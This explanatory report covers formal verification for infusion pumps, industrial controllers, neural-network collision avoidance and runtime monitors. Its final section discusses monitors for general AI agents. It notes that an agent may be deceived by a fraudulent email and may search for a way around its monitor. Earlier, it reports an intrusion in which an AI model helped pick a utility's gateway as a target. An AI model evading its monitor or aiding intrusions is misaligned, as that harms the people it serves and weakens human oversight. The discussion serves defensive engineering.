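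Neither IEC 62304 nor this guidance has an equivalent of DO-333, the aviation supplement that sets out how proof can replace tests. IEC 62304 lets manufacturers choose how to verify individual units, so an assessor could accept a proof there, but it requires integration and system tests. *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) goes through the standard stage by stage and adds proof to the existing checks without removing unit tests.

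Malhotra and colleagues, some of whom work for a company that sells verification, also argue that proofs make devices easier for regulators to trust. They cite the FDA's page about its pump research, where the agency encourages formal models but does not promise certification credit for them. A manufacturer therefore has to pay for both the proof and the tests.

### A dose limiter

Hospital pumps already limit doses in software, as *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure* describes. Suppose a pump delivers a drug in strokes of 0.1 ml, and the contract is that it delivers no more than 10 ml, or 100 strokes, in any hour.

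A simple limiter counts the volume delivered and resets the counter on the hour. At 5 ml a minute, a patient could receive 20 ml, twice the hourly limit, in the four minutes around a reset.

| Time | Counter | Delivered in the past 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 9:58 | 0 ml | 0 ml |
| Just before 10:00 | 10 ml | 10 ml |
| 10:00, after the reset | 0 ml | 10 ml |
| 10:02 | 10 ml | 20 ml |

An engineer who wrote "in any clock hour" in the contract could prove this limiter correct.

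A sliding window looks back over the past 60 minutes instead. The limiter stores the times of the last 100 strokes, with `i` marking the oldest, and runs this code before each new one:

```
if now - times[i] >= hour then
    times[i] := now
    i := (i + 1) mod 100
    deliver one stroke
```

The code lets the pump deliver a stroke only if the hundredth stroke before it was at least an hour ago. The first and last of any 101 consecutive strokes are therefore at least an hour apart, so no hour, counting its last instant but not its first, can contain more than 100 strokes, or 10 ml.

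For some patients an interruption is as dangerous as an overdose, so the engineer should also prove that the limiter refuses a stroke only when it has already allowed 100 in the past hour. This code satisfies that property.

If the clock is a 32-bit counter of milliseconds, it wraps around to zero every 49.7 days. The subtraction in the condition above still gives the right answer across the wrap, but `now >= times[i] + hour` does not. In the last hour before the counter wraps, the sum overflows to a small number and the pump can exceed the limit. The counter also has to be one that nobody can adjust, or moving the clock forward for summer time would allow another 10 ml.

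If the pump loses its list of delivery times when the battery fails, how it should restart is a medical decision. It could restart as if it had delivered nothing, which risks a double dose, or as if it had just delivered the full 10 ml, which withholds the drug for an hour. Saving the list in permanent memory avoids this decision, as long as that memory works.

The proof covers only the pump's strokes, so the patient can still receive the wrong drug or dose. If a doctor prescribes the wrong drug or a nurse mistakenly sets the limit to 100 ml, the limiter will still enforce the limit it was given. If a pharmacist prepares the drug at ten times the intended strength, 10 ml contains ten times the dose. If the line is blocked, the pump may count strokes whose drug never reaches the patient, and the built-up pressure may release it all at once when the blockage clears. A worn mechanism that delivers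 0.11 ml a stroke would give 11 ml instead of 10 ml.

### How many recalls could proof prevent?

Software causes a minority of device recalls. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, analysed 43,100 recalls of devices cleared through the FDA's main route for moderate-risk products. Software was the recorded cause of 3,715, or 9 percent. For AI-enabled devices the share was 46 percent, but that group had only 162 recalls. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports a higher share in a different sample, 85 of 113 recalls. Its examples include lost scans and scans sent to several patients, faults that ordinary software can also have.

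The best available count of pump recall causes comes from a consultant's blog. In *FDA Infusion Pump Recalls*, Chen (2026) searched the stated reasons for 1,180 recalls and found "software" in 145 and "alarm" in 124. Chen calls these the dominant causes, but the two words appear in at most 23 percent of the recalls. Keyword counts can also miss software faults that the manufacturer described in other words.

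Recent cases suggest which of these recalls a proof might have prevented. MedTech Dive reports that on some of Fresenius Kabi's Ivenix pumps, entering a rate with two leading zeroes could freeze the screen and interrupt treatment. The FDA put the pumps' recall, which also covered a battery fault, in its most serious class. Trying to prove that the pump handles every possible entry would have exposed the freeze.

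Two recalls of ICU Medical pumps involved missing warnings. In the first, one sequence of steps could bypass the alert for the maximum dose, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-1991-2025*. In the second, a pump could start an infusion without warning that the dose was outside a recommended limit. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Plum Solo Precision IV Pump* (2026) attributes this to a change in the software design. Model checking is good at finding sequences of steps that skip a warning, provided engineers repeat it after each change.

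Proof would have been less useful in other cases. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0966-2026* describes ICU Medical drug-library software that accepted concentration limits to one decimal place instead of three, so a hospital could not enter a limit of 0.125. A proof would have caught this only if the specification had included the required precision. Baxter recalled pumps that had received software meant for another model, and FDA's *Infusion Pump Correction* concerns pumps that were dropped or jarred.

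These cases are not a random sample, so any estimate is rough. Proofs would prevent about 4 percent of all pump recalls if they prevented a third of those that mention software, and at most 11 percent if they prevented half of those that mention software or alarms. The share of harm prevented could be quite different, because one recall may cover a few hundred pumps and another several hundred thousand. Many mistakes also never lead to a recall. *A review of human factors and infusion pumps* cites a study that found errors in up to 60 percent of infusions, including wrong rates and missing labels.

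### Where manufacturers could start

The dose limiter is the best first target. It is small and its rule is exact. If it has sole control of the motor and its own protected memory, it can stop an overdose whatever the rest of the software does. Several manufacturers could share one formally verified design and set their own limits and stroke volumes.

Alarms should come next. Engineers could model every route through the pump's screens and prove that none starts an infusion above a limit without a warning. They would also need to specify when the pump must stay silent because, as Jean notes, users tend to ignore pumps that warn them too often.

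The third target is the code that reads keypad entries, drug libraries and network messages. The basic property to prove is that no input can crash the pump or corrupt its memory, and specifying it takes little medical knowledge. Where the existing code is too large to prove, a small checker may be enough. Venugopalan and colleagues left a 14,500-line pump driver unproved and put a checker between it and the pump to confirm that each insulin command matched what the app had ordered. In their tests, they made the driver add, drop or alter commands, and the checker caught every case.

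Before submitting a new pump, a manufacturer could ask the FDA how reviewers would treat the proofs, then include them in the assurance case and still run all the usual tests. After several such submissions, the FDA could compare what the proofs found with what the unit tests found, and decide which tests later applicants may leave out.

The generic pump requirements also need another look. An AI agent could draft formulas for many of the 23 that needed a more detailed model, and clinicians could check the formulas using examples. For the vague requirements, clinicians and engineers would first have to agree on a number, such as how many seconds a low flow may stop before the patient is at risk.

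## Power, water and industrial control

Power stations, waterworks and factories rely on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that read sensors and operate pumps, valves and switches. A PLC usually repeats a fairly simple program for years, which makes the program a good candidate for proof. But operators keep the equipment for a long time and are reluctant to change it.

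### How a plant is controlled

A PLC repeats a loop called the scan cycle, typically every 1 to 100 milliseconds. According to *ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026), the controller first copies all its sensor readings into memory. It then runs the program once from top to bottom, using only that copy, and sends the results to the pumps and valves. Finally, it handles network messages and starts again.

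Ordinary controllers keep levels, pressures and flows near their targets. Many plants also have a separate protection system, which acts only when a reading crosses a limit and then shuts off whatever is dangerous. Its program can be much simpler than the one that runs the plant, as with the shutdown computers at Darlington.

A network joins the controllers to the operators' screens and to software that supervises the whole site. A gateway often connects this network to the company's office computers so staff can monitor the plant. An attacker who breaks into the office network may therefore find a route to the pumps.

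### Checking a pump's protection logic

Suppose a pump overheats if it runs without water. The controller should stop it after three scans in a row without flow, though a real limit would be several seconds. An operator can restart the pump with a reset button. The program keeps the values of `dry`, `trip` and `run` between scans. `dry` starts at 0, and `trip` and `run` start as false.

```
1  if run and not flow then dry := dry + 1 else dry := 0
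2  if dry >= 3 then trip := true
3  if reset then trip := false
4  run := start and not trip
```

The engineer wants to prove that at the end of every scan, if `dry` is at least 3, then `run` is false.

The scan cycle makes this program easy to model. The inputs cannot change during a scan, so the model checker can treat the four lines as a single step from the old values to the new ones. It then lets each input be true or false in every scan and searches for a sequence that violates the property. Here it finds one:

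| Scan | start | flow | reset | dry | trip | run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | 0 | No | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | 1 | No | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | 2 | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | 3 | No | Yes |

In the fourth scan, line 2 trips the pump and line 3 immediately cancels the trip. A quick press of the reset button delays the stop by only one scan, but if the button jams, the pump keeps running dry. A tester who pressed reset only after the pump had stopped would miss this fault.

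The engineer can swap lines 2 and 3, so that the trip overrides the reset. Whatever values a scan starts with, a count of 3 or more now sets `trip` to true, and line 4 turns the pump off. This argument covers every scan, however long the controller runs.

The pump can still burn out. With the button jammed, the repaired program turns the pump off for one scan, clears the trip and runs the pump dry for another three. The program satisfies the property, but the property is too weak to prevent this. The engineer also has to require that the pump stay off until somebody releases the button and presses it again.

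A bounded check of the first three scans would have missed the original error. If the limit were 5 seconds and each scan took 100 milliseconds, the check would have to cover 51 scans.

### PLCverif at CERN

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, developed an open-source tool called PLCverif for model checking programs that run on programmable logic controllers (PLCs). According to *PLCverif* (2022), PLC programmers are discouraged from using model checking because the mathematical model is difficult to write and many real programs have too many states to search. The tool builds the model from the program automatically and simplifies it before the search.

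*Applying Model Checking to Highly-Configurable Safety Critical Software* (Fernández, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that protects people from the beam of the SPS, one of CERN's accelerators. The SPS has 16 access zones, whose controllers all run the same program with different settings. One function decides whether the doors and emergency handles in a zone are in a safe state. Its inputs and settings have about 2¹⁸⁴⁶ possible combinations, and the model-checking tool PLCverif proved a property of this function for all of them in 41 seconds.

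Two checks on another function failed. In one case the program was right, but the formula in the documentation lacked a variable. In the other, the program had the wrong conditions for releasing an access key, and the engineers corrected it before the system went into service. Some other functions had too many states to check.

A water company could use the same approach by running one general program at all its pumping stations. A single proof of that program could cover every permitted combination of settings. The company would still have to check that each station's settings matched its pumps and pipes, much as railway engineers check their track data.

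CERN has also verified a program for a control system that keeps people away from radiation at GSI, a laboratory in Germany. Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service*, describe three independent teams: GSI wrote the requirements, one CERN team wrote the program and another verified it. As far as they knew, no organisation had previously trusted another to verify a complete safety-critical PLC program in real use.

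The program used functions whose code Siemens, the controller's manufacturer, keeps secret. The verifiers had to run each function in a simulator, record its behaviour and write their own version to match. One function, which checks that a device has responded to a command, took about 100 lines of code and six test tables of 25 cycles each. The proof therefore assumes that the real function matches this version even in situations nobody simulated.

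Across CERN's projects, the most common problem was incomplete requirements. For example, one rule might turn an output on and another turn it off, with no stated priority between them. The pump's trip and reset rules also lack a stated priority.

CERN and GSI are research laboratories with unusual expertise. In public infrastructure, Finnish nuclear plants already use model checking. *Formal Methods* (2020), a guide to industrial practice, also cites Dutch work on the PLC software of the Algera bridge and the control system of a storm surge barrier. However, most of the research covered by *A Survey of Static Formal Methods for Building Dependable Industrial Automation Systems* (2021) was at levels 3 to 5 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, well short of routine use.

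Dantas and colleagues point out that PLCverif cannot read ladder diagrams, a graphical language used for more than 60 percent of installed PLC programs in North American and Japanese manufacturing. Its default checker covers only a limited number of scans, although users can choose another that covers every scan. Dantas and colleagues offer a rival tool that handles ladder diagrams and unlimited scans, but they have evaluated it on only 18 benchmark programs.

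### What IEC 61508 recommends

IEC 61508, the general safety standard, gives formal proof more weight at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). The middle column below shows the 1998 edition's advice on verifying code, as reproduced in *The Safety Integrity Levels of IEC 61508 and a Revised Proposal* by Hennell, Woodcock and Woodward. The last column comes from the 61508 Association's guide for assessors using the 2010 edition, *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023).

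| Level | Formal proof of code, 1998 | Minimum rigour to aim for, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | No recommendation | Few or no objective criteria, as in tests based on judgement |
| SIL 2 | Recommended | The same as SIL 1 |
| SIL 3 | Recommended | Objective criteria where available, such as measured test coverage |
| SIL 4 | Highly recommended | The highest available, such as formal proof |

The guide also calls for a formal method to specify the safety function at SIL 4. At SIL 3, a specification tool or a semi-formal notation is enough.

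None of this makes formal methods compulsory. According to *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* (2020), major European companies have repeatedly blocked attempts to make them mandatory at SIL 4. A plant whose protection functions are all at SIL 3 or below has even less reason to use them.

The recommendation is also vague. Ladkin's *The Use of Formal Methods* gives the example of a company whose summer intern proves that a design meets its requirements. The company then asks whether it has followed the standard. Perhaps it has, but the intern may have misread the requirements, or the programmers may have changed the design since. Ladkin wants assessors to ask about specific tasks, such as whether anyone has proved that the source code meets the design.

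IEC's 2024 technical specification takes a similar approach. It defines "assurance points", each made up of two items, such as a design and a program, and a property of the pair that engineers could prove. The specification could also help with conflicting requirements like trip and reset. *Proposal for Improving the Applicability of Formal Methods* (2015) found that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 did not require anyone to check safety requirements for consistency or completeness, and proposed a document of this kind to explain how to check them.

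Operators rarely deal with these tables directly. The assessors' guide covers the software built into a controller, which is the manufacturer's responsibility. A plant's own program falls under sector standards, such as IEC 61511 for the process industry. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues report that IEC 61511 recommends formal methods for specifying requirements. The tools are immature and the GSI project is novel, so operators probably seldom go further.

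### Old equipment and closed languages

A controller can remain in use long after its manufacturer stops updating it. A recent example is the XWEB EVO, which manages refrigeration in supermarkets. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) reports that attackers are exploiting two of the 14 flaws that the security company VulnCheck disclosed in the device, and that its manufacturer has issued no patches since March. Formally verifying a new version would not protect the controllers already in shops.

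Proof tools also need an exact definition of the programming language. PLC manufacturers have their own dialects and secret functions, so a tool that works for one brand may not work for another. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes the same problem with COBOL, an old language still common in finance and government. Each manufacturer's version needs its own definition, so researchers have little incentive to write one.

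AI could help reconstruct such definitions by proposing a model, comparing it with a simulator and correcting the differences, as CERN's engineers did by hand. But a small water company may have nobody who can judge the result. It would probably need a service like CERN's or a product that comes with a proof.

Even when a patch exists, installing it may require a shutdown. If a plant updates its controllers once a year, a newly published flaw stays unpatched for six months on average. Clubic reports VulnCheck's estimate that the median time between a flaw's publication and its first exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

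### More known flaws, and an intrusion near Monterrey

By mid-November, VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 software flaws published in 2026, over twice as many as in all of 2025. It attributes most of the increase to researchers using AI. In *100.000 CVEs*, Cornelißen (2026) compares VulnCheck's total with another count, which had reached 97,664, against 48,150 for all of 2025.

The increase in danger is harder to measure. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) attributes part of the rise in recorded flaws to organisations, including VulnCheck, expanding their catalogues and adding old records. VulnCheck says attackers exploit about 1.4 percent of flaws and that this share is stable. If so, the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled along with the total. But The Business Times' *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026)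 reported in July that the US government's list of exploited flaws showed no rise.

Public counts also leave out flaws that companies find and fix privately. CNA reports that partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives defenders access to its most capable models for security work, found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Companies that can install updates quickly should benefit, but operators of old controllers may benefit much less, because attackers can study a published fix before the operators can install it.

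According to *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, an unknown intruder compromised the office network of a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico in January 2026, with help from commercial AI models. One of the models, Anthropic's Claude, identified a gateway to the utility's control systems as a valuable target. The attempt to log in to the gateway failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the control systems.

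Dragos is concerned that current AI models can help an intruder with no knowledge of industrial equipment find it much faster. It does not think these models give attackers new ways to manipulate the equipment.

Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* cites the incident as a reason to prove software correct rather than keep patching it. The incident is weak support for that argument, because the intruder tried to guess a password, which does not require a flaw in the gateway's code. The counts of flaws are better support, though Galois sells this kind of proof work.

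### Gateways, protection logic and parsers

A formally verified gateway is probably the best first step for old equipment. It would be a small computer between the office network and the controllers, much like the verified firewall that ARIA's programme considered as a demonstration. Suppose a site allows office staff to read any value and to set a tank's target level anywhere between 500 and 1,500 mm. The gateway's specification would require it to forward these requests and block all other messages.

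Engineers could prove the gateway correct for every possible list, as CERN did for its access zones, so operators could write their own lists and share the cost of one proof. If the proof cost $2 million and 1,000 sites used the gateway, each would pay $2,000, plus the cost of the device, its installation and staff time to write and check the list. The controllers would need no new software and could often keep running during the installation.

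At Monterrey, a gateway that only let readings out would have stopped the intruder from sending commands from the office network, even with the right password. A strong password and a well-configured ordinary firewall might also have blocked those commands. The proof adds assurance that no flaw in the gateway's code lets forbidden messages through.

The gateway would still forward a harmful command if it was on the list. An intruder who could start and stop a pump might do so every few seconds until the motor failed. The engineer could prevent this with a limit on starts per hour, like the drug pump's dose limiter. But the gateway could not stop someone from plugging an infected laptop into the network behind it.

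Proved protection logic would prevent accidents as well as some attacks, because it limits the damage from a dangerous command whether it comes from an intruder, a tired operator or a faulty program. Engineers can export an existing program and check it while the plant keeps running, so they need a shutdown only if they find something to correct. Writing exact requirements for each program takes the most effort. For new installations, *The CLEARSY Safety Platform* (2020) describes a controller that engineers without expertise in proof can program, with automatic proof replacing unit and integration tests.

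Protection logic cannot make a stuck valve close or correct a limit that somebody set too high. An attacker who can replace the program can also remove the proof's guarantees. An attacker who only wants to cut off the water may be able to feed the protection system false readings, so that it shuts down the pumps as specified.

A formally verified message parser would stop malformed messages from crashing a controller or taking it over. AI agents can already prove this kind of property for much larger decoders, so the proof may be the easiest step. Usually only the manufacturer can put a new parser into a controller, and each operator then has to install the update. The parser would also still accept a harmful command if it were correctly formed, such as one to empty a reservoir.

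| Step | Main costs | Main benefit | What it would not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved gateway | A new device, and a list of permitted messages for each site | Protects old controllers without changing them | Harmful commands on the list, or an attacker already behind the gateway |
| Proved protection logic | Exact requirements for each program, and perhaps a shutdown to correct it | Limits damage from both accidents and attacks | Stuck valves, wrong limits, false readings or a replaced program |
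| Proved message parser | An update from the manufacturer, which each operator must install | Malformed messages cannot take over the controller | Harmful commands in the correct form |

In an old plant, the parser belongs in the gateway, where it can reject malformed messages before they reach controllers that nobody will update. The operator can have the protection logic checked while the plant is running and correct any errors during the next planned shutdown.

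## Surrounding a learned component with proved ones

Pumps, gateways and flight controls mostly follow rules that people wrote. A driverless car also depends on learned components, such as neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training. Engineers can try to prove properties of the network itself, or they can leave it unproved and surround it with simpler, proved components that limit what it can make the car do.

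### Collision-avoidance networks

The best-known attempt to prove properties of a neural network concerns ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its designers stored the advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which may be too large for certified aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to imitate the table in less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 neurons. It takes in the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five pieces of advice: carry on, or make a weak or strong turn to either side.

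Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If we knew which neurons output 0, the rest of the calculation would be a linear formula, which is easy to check. But 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of zero and non-zero outputs. *Reluplex* (2017) describes a tool that examines the two cases separately only for neurons where it has to. Often it had to do this for only about a tenth of the neurons, because the limits it had calculated by then determined which case applied to each of the others.

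The tool checked ten properties, including these four:

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the advice is never to carry on | 42 | Proved for all, in about 8 hours |
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for carrying on stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41; the tool ran out of time on 4 |
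| In similar conditions, carrying on never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1; counterexamples for 35 |
| If the aircraft are at very different heights, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | The tool ran out of time |

Because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, the researchers decided that the 35 counterexamples were acceptable, which meant that the specification was at fault.

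All ten properties concern a single piece of advice, but an aircraft receives new advice every second. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked whether following the advice prevents collisions. They assumed favorable conditions, with perfect sensors, instant turns and another aircraft that flies straight at constant speed. Their method worked backwards from near-collisions and usually took less than a minute to find a starting point that led to one. In one case, the network turned the aircraft back when it was already moving out of the other's path.

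Random simulation was much worse at finding these cases. Batches of 1.5 million encounters at the same height averaged about 17 near-collisions, and batches in which the aircraft started at different heights usually had none. Bak and Tran proved safety for an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but only for a version of the system that rounds the networks' inputs. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) reports proofs for similar networks, and those proofs also depend on limits on how the aircraft move.

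### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

Tools have become much faster since then. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports on seven tools that tried to prove or refute properties of networks. The organisers allowed 116 seconds for each of the ACAS Xu questions, some of which had originally taken days. In the main track, the winning tool produced 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples.

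The largest network had 138 million parameters, but the questions about it concerned small changes to particular images, sometimes to a single pixel. Another benchmark used vision transformers, a more complicated kind of network, which its designers cut down to two or three layers to make them easier to verify.

Three of the seven tools also gave wrong answers or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The worst, with 55 such results, relies on sampling and does not produce real proofs. Some counterexamples worked on one processor but not on another because the processors rounded numbers differently. Kaulen and colleagues eventually want every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, as proof assistants already do.

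A second competition covers networks that control a moving system. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a cruise-control network with five layers of 20 neurons. Two cars are travelling at about 30 m/s, 79 to 100 metres apart, when the front car starts to slow down. One tool took about three seconds to prove that the gap stays safe for the next five seconds.

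The same tool had less success with a relative of ACAS Xu that tells pilots to climb or descend. When pilots responded in the worst way the rules permit, the tool proved safety for one of four starting conditions and found violations in the other three. These results cover ten seconds of flight and starting heights within a range of four feet.

### Robustness and safety

Many of the competition questions are about robustness. Let f(x) be the network's answer for an image x. The network is robust at x, within a limit ε, if

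f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε.

Robustness is useful because an attacker can sometimes change a network's answer by altering an image too slightly for people to notice. But a robust network can still be wrong, since one that answered "the road is clear" for every image would be perfectly robust. The two vision transformers in the 2025 competition classified only about 60 percent of unaltered images correctly, and a proof of robustness around a correctly classified image gives no information about the ones they got wrong.

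The limit ε may also have little to do with how images change on a road. One benchmark tests whether a network still recognises an object after the camera moves about a hundredth of a millimetre, but a car's camera moves much further between one picture and the next. Fog, glare or a fallen traffic cone can greatly change thousands of pixels, and nobody has a formula that defines exactly which images contain a cone.

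### A monitor and a simple backup

Engineers can avoid these problems by not relying on the network to be right. They let it drive and add a runtime monitor that checks whether the car can still stop in time. If the car is about to lose that ability, the monitor gives control to a backup that only brakes.

Suppose the car is approaching a stationary obstacle at speed v and can brake at a rate a. Stopping takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the car travels v²/2a while braking. It also travels vt during the reaction time t. At 20 m/s, with braking at 5 m/s² and a reaction time of half a second, the stopping distance is

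20²/(2 × 5) + 20 × 0.5 = 40 + 10 = 50 m.

If the distance sensor can be wrong by 2 metres, the monitor should act at a reading of 52 metres.

This rule has a mistake that is easy to miss: the network may accelerate during the reaction time. If it can accelerate at up to A = 2 m/s², the car could be travelling at 21 m/s when the brakes take hold. The safe reading becomes

S = vt + At²/2 + (v + At)²/2a + e,

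where e is the sensor error. For this car, S = 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 + 2 = 56.35 m, so the simpler rule was more than 4 metres short. An engineer trying to prove the simpler rule would find that the proof failed.

With the corrected rule, the theorem is that a car that starts at rest never hits the obstacle, whatever the network does. It relies on these assumptions:

- The obstacle does not move towards the car.
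- Every distance reading is within e of the true distance, and the speed readings are exact.
- The car never accelerates faster than A, and its brakes always achieve at least a.
- No more than t seconds pass between the last reading that let the network drive and the moment the brakes take hold.
- Nothing can override the backup or alter the monitor. A separation kernel can protect the monitor from the network's software.

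The proof starts from the last reading above S. At that moment, the true distance was more than S − e. Before the brakes take hold, the car travels at most vt + At²/2 and reaches a speed of at most v + At. This leaves more than (v + At)²/2a, which is enough distance to stop.

The proof does not depend on the network's size or training, so engineers can retrain the network without redoing the proof. But if ice halves the braking deceleration to 2.5 m/s², a car that starts to react at a true distance of 56.35 metres could hit the obstacle at about 14.5 m/s. The theorem also does not cover traffic behind the car. Stopping on a freeway can cause a crash, so a real backup might have to steer to the shoulder, which is much harder to prove safe.

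Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, combine this kind of theorem with a proof about the network. Their example is a car following another that drives at constant speed. They first prove that a range of accelerations is safe for a journey of any length, then derive a formula for which accelerations are allowed at each distance and speed. A monitor could evaluate that formula while the car drives, or a tool can prove in advance that the network always satisfies it. The advance proof gives a guarantee with no time limit, unlike the five-second result for cruise control, but it is practical only for networks small enough to verify.

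### Proving the monitor's code

A proof of the switching rule does not show that the monitor's program follows the rule. NASA engineers write monitors in Copilot, a language for short specifications, and a compiler translates each specification into C. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that proves, for each monitor, that the generated C matches the specification.

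The tool shows that the specification and the program start in matching states, still match after every step, and always raise the same alarms. For a simple thermostat, this takes 44 small theorems, which an automatic solver proves.

The work took just under a year and revealed several bugs in Copilot. One bug made the generated code return 1 instead of 0 for the sign of zero. Engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center have used the tool on monitors for drones, including one that warns of dangerous changes such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal.

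The tool still relies on the C compiler and the code that responds to an alarm being correct. It normally checks only that both versions perform the same floating-point operations in the same order. For the stopping rule, this check would show that the program calculates the formula for S as written, but the engineer would have to account for rounding errors separately.

### Rules for learned components

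Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, requires engineers to trace code to requirements, which they cannot do for the individual weights of a neural network. EASA's proposed AI rules were still unfinished in September 2026. An industry standard, ASTM F3269, already describes how to limit the behaviour of complex aircraft functions with a monitor and a backup.

Proofs about networks may eventually count as evidence as well. For the 2025 competition, Collins Aerospace contributed a network that predicts how long an aircraft part will last. The company described checking the correctness and robustness of such networks as a crucial step in showing that they have no unintended functions.

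Carmakers work with several standards, none of which requires a formal proof of a neural network. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers hazards in a car that works as designed, such as a camera system that does not recognise an overturned lorry. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on AI. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, while states such as California decide whether driverless cars may use their roads.

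### When the monitor needs learned perception

The stopping rule assumes that the monitor has the distance to the obstacle. Radar or a laser scanner can measure the distance to a lorry without a neural network. But a car also has to distinguish a plastic bag from a rock, and an open lane from a closed one, and usually only a learned component can do that.

If the monitor uses the same perception network as the main controller, both can fail at the same time. If the network does not detect a stopped vehicle, for example, the controller keeps driving, the monitor receives no distance to compare with S, and the car crashes.

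Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, consider this the main difficulty in guarding AI with simpler components. They suggest using several different kinds of perception, limiting the car to narrowly defined conditions, and guarding the learned parts of a monitor with still simpler monitors. If two detectors each missed one obstacle in 1,000 and failed independently, both would miss only one in a million. But heavy rain or an unfamiliar vehicle may cause both to fail, so engineers cannot assume independence.

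### Waymo's freeway suspension

Waymo's driverless taxis show how much depends on perception. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the company claims 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But on 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered a closed construction area on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

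California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways on 11 November. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company then stopped freeway rides in all its markets. Waymo said the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions.

Similar incidents had already led Waymo to pause freeway rides in May and recall nearly 3,900 vehicles in June. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* attributes the recall to software that failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. The company resumed freeway rides in July, but the repairs did not prevent further incidents.

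Whether a proof could have prevented the November incidents depends on which rule engineers had proved.

| Rule | What the car must know | Could a proof have prevented an incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Always be able to stop before an obstacle | The distance to the obstacle | No, because a car can enter a closed road without hitting anything |
| Never enter a section listed as closed | An up-to-date list of closures | Yes, if the Route 101 closure was on the list |
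| Never drive past cones that close a lane | Which objects are cones, and which lanes they close | Only if the perception software recognised them |
| Never pass police who are slowing traffic | What the police vehicles are doing | Only if the perception software recognised it |

The rule about listed closures seems the most promising. Road authorities could publish closures in a form that cars can read, and engineers could prove that the route planner never sends a car into one. Somebody would still have to update the list whenever a crew moved its cones, and the rule would not help with an unplanned closure or a police manoeuvre. Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco, quoted in WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), said that a driverless car often "can't understand context".

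Such errors may be too frequent even if they are rare. In May, Waymo said its cars safely navigated more than 10,000 construction zones a day, according to SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026). The company's recall report described more than a dozen incursions into closed freeway work zones. If these happened over two months, the cars failed about once in 50,000 construction zones. The failure rate on freeways was probably higher, since the 10,000 presumably includes zones on city streets. Bloomfield and Rushby put the usual target for critical computer systems at less than one failure in a billion demands.

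### Monitors for general AI agents

The same arrangement can limit an AI agent that works through software, as long as the agent's actions pass through a narrow interface and the harm is easy to define. If an agent pays a company's bills, for example, a proved monitor like the drug pump's dose limiter could block any payment that would take the total for the past 24 hours above $5,000, even if the agent split a large payment into small ones. Engineers would also have to make sure the agent had no other way to pay, such as a stored card number.

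But the monitor would approve a $900 payment to a fraudster whose email had deceived the agent. To block it, the monitor would have to check whether the invoice was genuine, which can't be expressed as a formula. A second language model could make that check, but the same email might mislead it too, just as two perception networks might miss the same lorry.

An agent may also have no safe fallback like braking. A monitor can usually block a payment with little harm, but stopping an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records could leave staff without access to them. An agent may also search for a way around the monitor, which a network trained only to steer a car cannot do.

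Bloomfield and Rushby argue that guards work only where the safety requirements are well defined. For general-purpose AI, they put more weight on resilience, the ability to recover after a failure. A company can recover from a fraudulent $900 payment, but Bloomfield and Rushby warn that resilience is unsuitable where the harm would be irreversible.
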